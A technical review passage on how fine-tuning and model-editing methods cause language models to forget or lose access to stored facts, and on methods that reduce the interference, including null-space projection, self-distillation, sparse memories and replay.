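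To find which weights produce the shift, Palit and colleagues also restored one group of weights at a time to its values before fine-tuning. In the transformer with MLP layers, the MLP weights accounted for 46% of the shift and the attention weights that write into the hidden state accounted for 47%, so this kind of forgetting is not limited to MLP layers.

### One direction in a pretrained model

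Palit and colleagues then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, and tracked 422 facts from CounterFact, 87% of which the model recalled at the start. In one set of runs, they trained it on random employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages for invented people. In the other, they trained it on links between real products and manufacturers that it could not recall. No new answer began with the same token as an old answer.

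Recall of the old facts first rose to about 93%, although the training data included none of them. OLMo had got 54 of the facts wrong before fine-tuning. For 47 of these, it already ranked the right answer first among the possible answers, but it gave a higher probability to a continuation that was not an answer. Training on documents full of facts corrected many of these 47 and none of the other 7, so the corrected facts had been stored but out of reach before fine-tuning.

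Recall then collapsed with both kinds of new facts. It later partly recovered with the invented people, but with the products it kept falling even after the model had learned them all.

A language model receives questions in many forms, so there is no single set of scores to average. Palit and colleagues edited the weights instead. They computed the total change in each weight matrix since the start of fine-tuning and removed its top singular component, the input-output channel that accounts for more of the change than any other. If fine-tuning writes all the new facts along a shared key direction, this channel should carry the common shift. It accounted for about 15% of the squared size of a typical update. As a control, they subtracted a random rank-one matrix of the same size. The table gives the percentage of facts recalled for the smaller of two sets of invented people.

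| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old, top direction removed | Old, random control | New facts, as trained | New, top direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 28 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 38 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 73 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 55 | 100 | 66 |

By step 400, recall had fallen 49 points for the invented people, and the edit restored 32 of them. For the products, recall had fallen 32 points, and the edit restored 24. Loss of access therefore accounted for about 65% of the net loss for the invented people and 75% for the products.

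The random control is weak because a random direction in a large space hardly overlaps any real key. Subtracting a matrix built on it should therefore change almost nothing, whatever caused the forgetting. Removing the second or third singular component would have been a stronger control.

After the edit, the model also failed to recall many of the new product facts, but the edit did more than undo some of the training. Palit and colleagues showed this by comparing models at equal accuracy on the new facts. With the top direction removed, one model recalled 34% of the product facts and 88% of the old ones. When ordinary training first reached 34% on the product facts, recall of the old ones was 73%.

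Palit and colleagues attribute the difference between people and products to what a name reveals. An invented person's name gives no clue to the employer. The shared direction can steer the model towards employers in general, but the model must then learn each person separately, and the shift becomes a hindrance. A product's name narrows the options, since a car model probably comes from a carmaker. The shared direction therefore keeps helping the model choose among the new answers, so γ_sh stays positive and training never undoes the shift.

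The explanation fits the equation, but the two datasets differ in other ways. One has people with four attributes each and 66 possible answers, and the other has products with one attribute and 407 manufacturers. A cleaner test would keep the same products and shuffle their manufacturers. If the explanation is right, the old facts should then recover. Most real fine-tuning data is more like the true product facts than the invented people, so longer training probably won't bring old facts back in practice.

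### Does it matter what the new answers are?

The collapse that Palit and colleagues describe depends on where the new answers lie, but Kaplan and colleagues found that the answers hardly matter. Training on place-like names did about the same damage whether the answers were real countries, invented countries or random labels. No held-out fact has an invented country or random label as its answer, just as no fact in A has an answer from B. On Palit and colleagues' account, those answers should therefore cause a collapse that real countries do not.

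The difference in timing could reconcile the two results. Kaplan and colleagues report how far accuracy fell from its peak, apparently as measured at the end of training, when the model had learned every new fact. They had also assigned the answers at random, so a town's name gave no clue to its country. Under these conditions, training should already have reversed most of the shift. The remaining loss would be erosion, which depends mainly on the keys, and a temporary collapse would not appear in the final figures.

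The training data also differed, because Kaplan and colleagues mixed in known facts, which counteract any shift away from real countries. Palit and colleagues similarly replayed 16 of the 128 old facts while fine-tuning their associative memory. For the facts they did not replay, this raised recall at its lowest point from 17% to 50%, but raised final recall only from 54% to 62%. Known facts in the training data should therefore make a collapse less severe but do little to prevent erosion.

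This second explanation is weaker for the largest runs. The replayed facts made up a third of each batch. If Kaplan and colleagues used the same 8,000 known facts as in their main experiment, those facts were less than 1% of the data in a run with a million new facts.

Researchers could test Palit and colleagues' account by repeating the comparison of real and invented countries without any known facts in the training data and checking the model every few steps. The account predicts a deep, temporary fall with invented countries, little or none with real ones, and similar losses at the end for both. If the temporary fall did not appear, their mechanism would not extend to this kind of fine-tuning.

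Such a run should also include random identifiers. If they overlap with real cities mostly through a component that all names share, the overlap would produce a shift common to all names, which later training would reverse. Training on identifiers paired with invented countries should then cause an early collapse but almost no lasting loss.

### Do the old facts move together or apart?

Findings about the hidden states also conflict. Kaplan and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between pairs of held-out subjects changed by about 0.07 on average, and concluded that the subjects had rearranged relative to each other. Palit and colleagues found that old facts at first move together.

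But a common shift can change these cosines too. In the associative memory, it raised the average cosine between old hidden states from 0.06 to 0.54, which would count as a large rearrangement under the measure Kaplan and colleagues used. Their figure also ignores the signs of the changes, so we can't tell from it whether the cosines mostly rose together.

They also found that similarity between held-out subjects and invented towns fell, which does suggest that the two groups moved separately. In the associative memory, old and new facts moved equally far along the shared direction, which should make them more similar. A common shift alone therefore probably doesn't explain what happened in Qwen.

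Timing probably matters here as well. Kaplan and colleagues followed these measures for 100 epochs with 10,000 new facts, which is more than 60,000 steps at 16 examples per batch. In Palit and colleagues' transformer with MLP layers, fact-specific movement overtook the common shift after about 90 steps and kept growing. Steps in the two studies are not equivalent because the batches and models differ, but under both accounts fact-specific movement should dominate late in a long run.

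The two groups also read the hidden state in different places. Kaplan and colleagues read it in layer 14, at the last token of the subject's name. Palit and colleagues read it at the end of the network, at the position where the model predicts the answer. Kaplan and colleagues would therefore have missed a shift that arises in later layers or at later tokens.

One fine-tuning run could resolve this disagreement. Every few steps, researchers could measure how far the hidden state has moved for each held-out city, in both places, and split that movement into the average over all cities and the remainder. If the average dominated early and the remainder dominated late, each group would be right about a different stage. If the remainder dominated from the start, the early common shift would not extend to Qwen.

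Neither group has tested whether the facts that Qwen lost are still in its weights. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the interference may damage recall without erasing the knowledge. Their main experiment used real unknown facts, such as the language of a creative work, which can often be guessed from the title. The product facts are similar, so part of the 15-point loss could be a shift that training never reversed. Removing the top singular direction from Qwen's weight updates would test this directly.

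### Facts written one after another

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained Qwen3-4B on 20 invented facts, one at a time, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they either repeated one statement in two formats or used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. After the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts if it had been trained on repeated statements, and 46% if it had been trained on varied examples.

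The result depended on how the later facts were trained. In a separate test, the model was trained on one fact and then on ten others, with the training of each part varied independently. The table gives the percentage of questions about the first fact that the model still answered correctly.

| | Later facts: repeated statement | Later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| First fact: repeated statement | 9.0 | 47.8 |
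| First fact: varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

O'Neill and colleagues then looked for traces of facts that seemed to be gone. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact after training with repeated statements. Learning the fact had raised the log-probability of a sentence stating it, and a median of 69% of this increase remained. Of the wrong answers, 69% contained material from a fact written later, as one would expect if later writes cause the model to give the newer facts' answers to questions about other subjects.

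However, a sentence can stay more probable even if the model has lost the fact. The model might retain the spelling of "Zorvathine" and that it is a metal, but not its melting point. Comparing the probabilities of the true sentence and a false one about the same metal would distinguish this from retaining the fact. O'Neill and colleagues point out that they did not recover the forgotten facts or identify how the model lost access to them. They also did not control the size of the updates, and a repeated statement changes the weights more than varied examples do.

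### What survives a direct edit?

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that the original answer usually survives model editing, even though editing seems to be the clearest case of overwriting. ROME, the editing method, replaces the old output for a subject's key with a new one. The researchers used 3,000 CounterFact edits to train a mask that sets a fixed selection of entries in the edited matrix to zero, then applied it to edits it had not been trained on.

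In GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, the mask removed 4.5% to 15.3% of the entries in an edited layer. After masking, the models preferred the original answer to the new one for 68% to 82% of the unseen ROME edits and 70% to 78% of the unseen MEMIT edits, compared with at most about 7% before masking. The mask could not have memorised the answers for these subjects, so the information must have come from the model.

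Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress facts instead of overwriting them. According to their analysis, an edit writes an unusually strong signal into the hidden state, attention in later layers amplifies it, and the original fact no longer reaches the output. The mask removed this excess attention and left the contributions of later MLP layers largely unchanged.

The reversal is less surprising given how ROME makes an edit. It adds a single outer product to the old matrix, so subtracting that product restores the old output exactly. ROME also multiplies every edit's key by the same matrix, C⁻¹, which enlarges the same rarely used directions. That may be why one mask disables so many edits, though Holmov and colleagues did not test this. Other layers may also hold copies of the fact, as Hase and colleagues' results suggest.

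These experiments test the mask only on the fact that each edit was meant to replace. They do not show whether it would also restore neighbouring facts that the edit damaged by accident. For a single edit it probably would, because the same outer product causes both changes. After thousands of edits, the accumulated changes may be much harder to separate from the original weights.

### The form of the question

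A model can also learn a fact but fail to produce it when the prompt is worded differently. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small language model, on the same invented capitals, always in the form "The capital of X is Y." One copy had earlier seen other capitals in five forms, such as questions and dialogues, and the other had seen them only as statements. Both completed the training sentence correctly more than 99% of the time. But when the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", the first copy gave the right capital in 97.7% of cases and the second in none.

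Four times as much training on the new facts did not help the second copy. Replacing the hidden state just before the answer with the one from the same position in the ordinary sentence raised its accuracy on list entries from 0% to 96.3%. Replacing the state at the country's name had no effect. Adding a single direction to the state before the answer raised accuracy to 92.1%. A direction derived from birth years also worked for capitals, so the correction contained nothing about any particular capital.

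Jang and colleagues studied new facts, not forgotten ones, but fine-tuning could hide old facts in the same way if it changed how the model responds to a particular form of question. This is unlikely to explain most of the forgetting in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, because their models answered the known training questions almost perfectly, and those questions had the same form as the held-out ones they failed.

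Large models also fail to recall some facts they have stored, even without further training. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), frontier models failed to recall 26% to 34% of the tested facts directly, but only 11% to 12% when they could reason first. Failures to recall a stored fact accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors. A forgetting test that asks for one direct answer to one wording will therefore count as lost some facts that the model could still produce. Asking about Milan in several forms and letting the model reason before it answers would catch many of these cases.

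## What reduces the interference, and what does it cost?

Writing a new fact changes the layer's output for a stored fact by the overlap between their keys times the error the write corrects. Researchers have tried to reduce the overlap, to limit how much the outputs change, to store new facts apart from old ones, and to keep old facts in the training data. Most of these methods have a drawback, such as weaker learning of the new facts or a larger model.

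### Writing around protected keys

ROME's whitening shrinks a write along the directions that many stored keys share. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024) uses null-space projection to remove those directions from the write altogether.

Let the columns of K₀ be the keys whose outputs should not change. Adding ΔW to the weights changes those outputs by ΔW K₀, so they stay the same if every row of ΔW is orthogonal to every protected key. The directions x that are orthogonal to all the protected keys, so that K₀ᵀx = 0, make up the null space. Let P be the matrix that keeps the part of a vector in the null space and deletes the rest. Then PK₀ = 0, and for any matrix Δ,

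(W + ΔP) K₀ = W K₀

Fang and colleagues take K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and find the null space from the much smaller matrix K₀K₀ᵀ. This matrix has the same null space as K₀ᵀ because xᵀK₀K₀ᵀx is the squared length of K₀ᵀx, so K₀K₀ᵀx is zero exactly when K₀ᵀx is zero.

AlphaEdit then minimises the squared error on the new fact plus the squared size of the change. In a series of edits, it also penalises changes to the facts written earlier. For a first edit with key k and error e, the solution is

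ΔP = e (Pk)ᵀ / (1 + kᵀPk)

Here the projected key Pk replaces ROME's C⁻¹k. Its inner product with every protected key is zero, so the edit does not change the protected facts. The edit applies only a fraction kᵀPk / (1 + kᵀPk) of the new fact's correction, so the model hardly learns the fact if the projection removes most of k.

### When the room runs out

In the two-city example, protecting Milan's key (1, 0) reduces Bergadena's key from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 0.6), so an update is still possible. If Athens, with the key (0, 1), is protected as well, the two protected keys span the plane, P is zero, and no update is possible. Protecting Turin instead of Athens would have the same effect, however close its key was to Milan's, because any two non-parallel keys span the plane.

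Projection can rule out an edit that would keep every stored answer correct. Suppose the memory is [[2, 0], [0, 2]]. The scores for Italy and Greece are then (2, 0) for Milan, (0, 2) for Athens and (1.6, 1.2) for Bergadena. Changing the lower-left entry to 1 moves Milan to (2, 1) and Bergadena to (1.6, 2.0) and leaves Athens at (0, 2), so all three answers are now right. Projection rules out this change because it moves Milan's output, although a stored answer stays correct as long as its margin is positive.

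In a real layer, 100,000 protected keys far outnumber the dimensions of the key space (16,384 in GPT-J), so there may be no direction orthogonal to all of them. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as free if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ is below 0.01, so the protection is approximate. The table gives their CounterFact scores for Llama 3 8B after 2,000 sequential edits.

| Method | Edited statements | Reworded | Neighbours |
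|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit beat MEMIT on all three measures, but its neighbourhood score still fell by about 22 points. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) found larger losses with a stricter test, which checked whether Llama 3 still generated the answers it had given before editing. After 1,000 edits in batches of 100, Llama 3 did so for 31.0% of the neighbouring facts with AlphaEdit and 74.2% with SUIT, the paper's own method.

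Before writing a new fact, SUIT removes the part of its key that is shared with other subjects' keys. To find this part, Park and colleagues collect the keys of 10,000 subjects and rank directions by their share of the keys' total squared length. They select the top directions until these account for a set share of the total (40% for Llama 3), then subtract the new key's component along them. They also restrict the change in the output to two directions, one for the new answer and one for the old.

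The shared part accounted for 81% of the squared change that AlphaEdit caused on neighbourhood prompts in the first edited layer, compared with 2% for SUIT. If AlphaEdit's projection had protected the shared directions, its figure should also have been close to zero. Perhaps the eigenvalue cut-off is too high for Llama 3, because a direction that many keys share can still have a small eigenvalue if the layer's activations are small.

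Removing more of the shared part protects neighbouring facts better, but beyond some point the edits start to fail and work less well on reworded questions. On zsRE, SUIT scored 85.7 on reworded questions with Llama 3, compared with 88.7 for AlphaEdit.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ManiEdit* that hard projection leaves too little room for new facts. They instead protect the model's original knowledge with a soft penalty that is larger along directions many keys use, much like ROME's whitening. They use projection only for the keys of earlier edits, so each edit uses up at most one direction per key. In a layer with 16,384 dimensions, 500 texts with ten keys each would leave at least 11,384 directions free.

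However, this does not fully protect earlier edits. The projection P removes the earlier keys, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues do not project the update they add to the weights. For a single new key k, the update still changes an earlier edit with key kᵢ in proportion to (Pk)ᵀC⁻¹kᵢ, which is not generally zero.

ManiEdit also chooses which tokens of a long text to use as keys, preferring those with a high value of kᵀC⁻¹k. This should help because the mean squared whitened overlap in the interference formula is 1/(kᵀC⁻¹k), so doubling kᵀC⁻¹k halves the mean squared interference for the same error.

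This choice of keys may matter more than the change from hard to soft protection. Liu, Zhang and colleagues wrote 500 long texts into Qwen2.5 7B and scored how closely its answers to reworded questions matched the targets. The null-space method EvoEdit scored 15.2 and ManiEdit scored 38.1. Giving EvoEdit ManiEdit's way of choosing keys raised its score by 13.1 points, more than half of the difference. ManiEdit also kept accuracy on three language-understanding tasks within about one point of the original model's. The study's main comparison leaves out AlphaEdit, so it is weak evidence about that method.

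### Making the edits orthogonal to what they share

Overlap also makes new facts interfere with one another. In *Orthogonal Representation Editing*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to write sets of 100 facts into Llama 3 8B. When the facts were unrelated, 86% of the edits succeeded. When they all had the form "The capital of [country] is [city]", the rate was 71% in French, 64% in Chinese and 56% when half were in each language. The sets contain different facts, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty.

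ORE leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains small added modules that change the hidden states. It uses 2,000 sentences of similar form to find the four directions along which the hidden states vary most, then removes those directions from the change each edit aims for. The orthogonality therefore applies to the vector an edit adds, not to its key.

ORE succeeded for 92% of the capitals, but orthogonality explains only part of its performance. In a test with 1,000 zsRE edits, leaving out orthogonality lowered success from 95.5% to 93.3% and success on reworded questions from 92.2% to 88.8%. The score on unrelated facts hardly changed (29.0 versus 29.2), so orthogonality helped the edits coexist but didn't protect old knowledge. After 2,000 zsRE edits in Qwen2.5 7B, ORE scored 35.4 on unrelated facts, below AlphaEdit's 39.0 and MEMIT's 41.7. ORE's added modules also have to run every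 time someone uses the model.

### Penalising changes in the output

Fine-tuning offers no list of keys to protect, but it allows a penalty on what the model predicts. In self-distillation, a frozen earlier copy of the model acts as the teacher, and the model in training, the student, pays a penalty for departing from the teacher's probabilities. Kaplan and colleagues train for one epoch on known facts, so that the teacher knows the question format but none of the new facts. They then train the student on the full mixture with the loss

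L = L_task + λ τ² KL(p ‖ q)

L_task is the usual cross-entropy loss. The second term averages over all the tokens in the training batch. p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities, computed after dividing the scores by a temperature τ. The KL divergence, Σ p_y log(p_y/q_y), is zero when p and q are equal. Kaplan and colleagues set λ to 1 and τ to 0.5.

The penalty also applies to the new facts, where it opposes the training. In the two-city example with probabilities, the teacher gives Greece a probability of 0.17 for Bergadena. Cross-entropy alone keeps pushing that probability towards 1, and the model misplaces Milan at the second step. With the penalty, the two balance when the probability reaches about 0.64. Bergadena's scores are then (0.51, 1.09) and Milan's are (1.13, 0.87), so the model places both cities correctly.

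A penalty on the weights could also stop this single write early. The two kinds of penalty differ when several weight changes would store the new fact equally well. A write that uses only the part of Bergadena's key orthogonal to Milan's leaves the fact about Milan intact, but it takes a weight change 1.67 times as large as the plain write. A weight penalty therefore favours the plain write, which makes the model misplace Milan. An output penalty favours the larger write if the batch contains Milan or a known city with a similar key. Kaplan and colleagues argue more generally that a penalty on size cannot take overlap into account, because the size of a write does not depend on the held-out fact's key.

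They compared self-distillation with four other methods on their mixture of 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. L2 penalises moving the weights away from an earlier snapshot. EWC (elastic weight consolidation) also does this, but with the strongest penalties on the weights that matter most to known facts. LoRA trains small low-rank additions to the weight matrices, and weight decay pulls all weights towards zero. The table gives the final percentages of correct answers at each method's best setting.

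| Method | Held-out facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Weight decay | 80.4 | 90.9 |
| L2 | 80.9 | 94.9 |
| EWC | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| LoRA | 83.4 | 94.8 |
| Self-distillation | 90.8 | 93.4 |

Self-distillation prevented most of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new facts by 1.2 points. A stronger EWC penalty raised held-out accuracy to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new facts. EWC normally estimates the importance of each weight separately, so it doesn't account for overlap along directions that combine many weights. The comparison may understate how well LoRA works, because Kaplan and colleagues tried only ranks 16 and 64, and rank 64 did better.

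They also tested which output tokens the penalty needs to cover, using 10,000 place-like names. Standard fine-tuning lowered performance on held-out facts by about 10 points. Applying the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens reduced the drop to about 3 points, while applying it to 76 random tokens left it at about 10. The most probable tokens include the rival answers that can overtake the right one.

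This result could also arise because self-distillation stops strengthening each new fact early. A penalty on random tokens would not do that, since they rarely include the new answer or its rivals. The comparison lacks a control in which standard training drops each new fact as soon as the model answers it correctly. If that control prevented as much forgetting as self-distillation, then self-distillation would work mainly by limiting overconfidence.

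Self-distillation also kept the keys more stable. The layer 14 hidden states of held-out subjects moved by a cosine distance of about 0.05, compared with 0.11 without self-distillation. They also move by about 0.05 with random identifiers. The smaller shift makes the forgetting law's assumption of fixed keys more realistic.

The main drawback of self-distillation is the extra compute, since each training step also needs the teacher's predictions. Using a teacher from before any fine-tuning slowed learning and gave the worst held-out accuracy of all the snapshots tried. After the first epoch, later snapshots gave less and less protection against forgetting. Self-distillation also did not help with facts the model could barely recall, on which accuracy was about 13% with it and 14% without. Even so, it is a better trade-off than removing the top direction of an update after training, which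 restored old facts in OLMo 2 1B but lost many of the new ones.

After fine-tuning on the instruction dataset Alpaca, held-out accuracy was 85.2% with self-distillation and 79.5% without. A judge model preferred the self-distilled model's answers to reference answers 52.3% of the time, against 50.5% for standard fine-tuning, a difference within the test's noise. These results show that self-distillation preserved old facts and writing quality, but not whether it preserved the model's ability to learn new facts from Alpaca, because Kaplan and colleagues did not measure how many it learned.

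### Storing new facts somewhere else

Freezing the MLP layers prevents most of the forgetting because the model learns almost no new facts. This suits a developer who only wants to change the model's style or format, although on Alpaca the judge preferred the frozen-MLP model's answers slightly less often (47.2%).

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a model with a memory layer in place of one MLP layer, to learn new facts without disturbing old ones. The memory has a million slots, each with a trained key and value. For each token, each of four heads picks the 32 slots whose keys match best and returns a weighted sum of their values.

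The interference calculation carries over. If sᵢ(x) is the weight that input x gives to slot i, training the values on a new fact moves the memory's output for an old fact in proportion to

Σᵢ sᵢ(new) sᵢ(old)

This is again a key overlap, but between vectors with a million entries, nearly all of them zero. If each token used 128 random slots, only about one pair of tokens in 60 would share a slot, and pairs with no shared slot would not interfere.

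Real inputs do share slots, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. When Lin and colleagues trained every slot that the new facts used, the model still forgot a lot. They therefore train only the slots with the highest score on TF-IDF, a formula from document search:

(share of the batch's reads that go to slot i) × log( (B + 1) / (bᵢ + 1) )

B is the number of background batches of general text, here 1,000, and bᵢ is the number of those batches that use slot i. A slot used in every batch scores zero. For a slot used in only nine, the logarithm is 4.6.

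Lin and colleagues taught 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, to models with 1.3 billion parameters. The score on NaturalQuestions, a separate question-answering test, fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods. Part of the sparse method's advantage came from the optimizer. They used plain gradient descent for the sparse method and AdamW, a variant of Adam, for the others. With AdamW, the sparse method forgot more, but still less than the other two. Switching the other two to plain gradient descent did not bring similar benefits.

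The memory takes extra storage for about a billion numbers, and the model needs it from pretraining onwards. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added smaller memories to a finished model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, and trained it on medical exam questions. The table gives the change in percentage points on that exam and on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. The KL rule, which they devised, chooses slots by comparing how often the model reads each one on the batch and on the background text.

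| Method | Medical exam | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +5.4 | −9.3 |
| LoRA | +4.6 | −6.3 |
| Added memory, KL rule | +2.5 | −0.4 |
| Added memory, TF-IDF rule | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Memory replacing MLP layers, KL rule | +1.0 | −7.7 |

The model with added memory forgot little but also learned less, and with Lin and colleagues' selection rule it learned almost nothing. A fairer test would stop LoRA when it had also gained 2.5 points and then compare the forgetting. The added memory made the model about 10.5% larger. The weaker learning could be due to the memory's size, only 16,384 slots in each of three layers, or to the brief training Gupta and colleagues gave it before the medical questions. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports better results from teaching models trivia. With sparse updates, the models learned quickly and forgot little, while full fine-tuning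 taught them little and badly damaged their mathematical reasoning.

Some recent models have a memory indexed by exact text. At each position, the model looks up a vector for each n-gram (a run of one or more tokens) that ends there. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) writes new facts by changing only these vectors. Bergadena and Milan share no n-gram, so writing a fact about one should not affect the other, however similar their hidden states are.

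Short and common n-grams still appear in many unrelated inputs, so EngramEdit penalises changes to their vectors more heavily. If a phrase contains one common and one rare n-gram, and the common one's penalty is nine times as large, the rare one's vector takes 90% of the change.

After 2,000 CounterFact edits to the model LongCat-Flash-Lite, EngramEdit succeeded for 99.5% of the edited statements and 97.0% of the reworded ones. The neighbourhood score was 85.2, compared with 86.8 before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of the vectors at the subject's last token also scored 85.2, so the protection comes mostly from where the facts are stored rather than from EngramEdit's penalty. But ordinary fine-tuning succeeded for only 59.1% of the reworded statements.

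A memory addressed by exact text lacks the overlap that helps a fact carry over to new wordings. Cai and colleagues compensate by having the model generate several phrasings of each fact before editing, which adds compute. About 2% of the unseen rewordings used none of the vectors updated for their fact, but these accounted for half of the failures on reworded statements.

Sharing also remains the main source of damage, since more than 92% of the new errors on unrelated questions involved an updated vector. Few subjects in CounterFact have more than one record, so it barely tests two facts about the same person, which would share that person's n-grams. The method also needs a model that already has such a memory.

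### Keeping old facts in the training data

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data, so the loss includes a term for the old facts. In the two-city example, training on Milan and Bergadena together gives the matrix [[2, −2.67], [0, 3.33]], which stores both facts. Null-space projection gives the same matrix when Milan is the only protected key and there is no penalty on the size of the change. In a linear memory with squared error, replaying a fact until its error is zero therefore has the same effect as projecting its key out of the write. With cross-entropy, replay is less strict because an old fact's scores can change as long as the right answer stays probable.

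The equivalence also suggests why replay may not protect facts that aren't replayed. Kaplan and colleagues included known facts in their training mixture, which is a form of replay. The model kept nearly all of them but lost many held-out facts that it had known equally well. In Palit and colleagues' associative memory, replay likewise did little for the final recall of old facts that weren't replayed. Replay might work better if the old examples were chosen for their closeness to the new facts, but neither group tried this.

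Replaying an old example takes about as much compute as training on a new one, so mixing the two equally doubles the compute for each pass through the new facts. Lin and colleagues add that the store of old examples grows as the model learns more, and that replay has to preserve what a modern model learned in several stages of training, including its ability to follow instructions. Developers who fine-tune someone else's model often have none of the original training data.

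A model can generate its own replay data instead, as in Marek and colleagues' Spanish experiment. There, a model could improve in Spanish without losing English only if it had spare capacity. Generating and reprocessing the text takes compute, and facts that the model rarely generates unprompted will rarely appear in the sample.

Writing new facts together also reduces the damage. Yu and colleagues used MEMIT to write 2,000 CounterFact facts into Llama 3 8B as a batch, and the neighbourhood score was 88.3. When Fang and colleagues used MEMIT to write 2,000 in sequence, the score was 51.6. A joint update can balance the new facts against one another and against the old keys, whereas each later edit in a sequence can disturb what was stored before it. Batching requires the developer to wait until all the facts are available, so it doesn't help when a model must learn each correction as it arrives.
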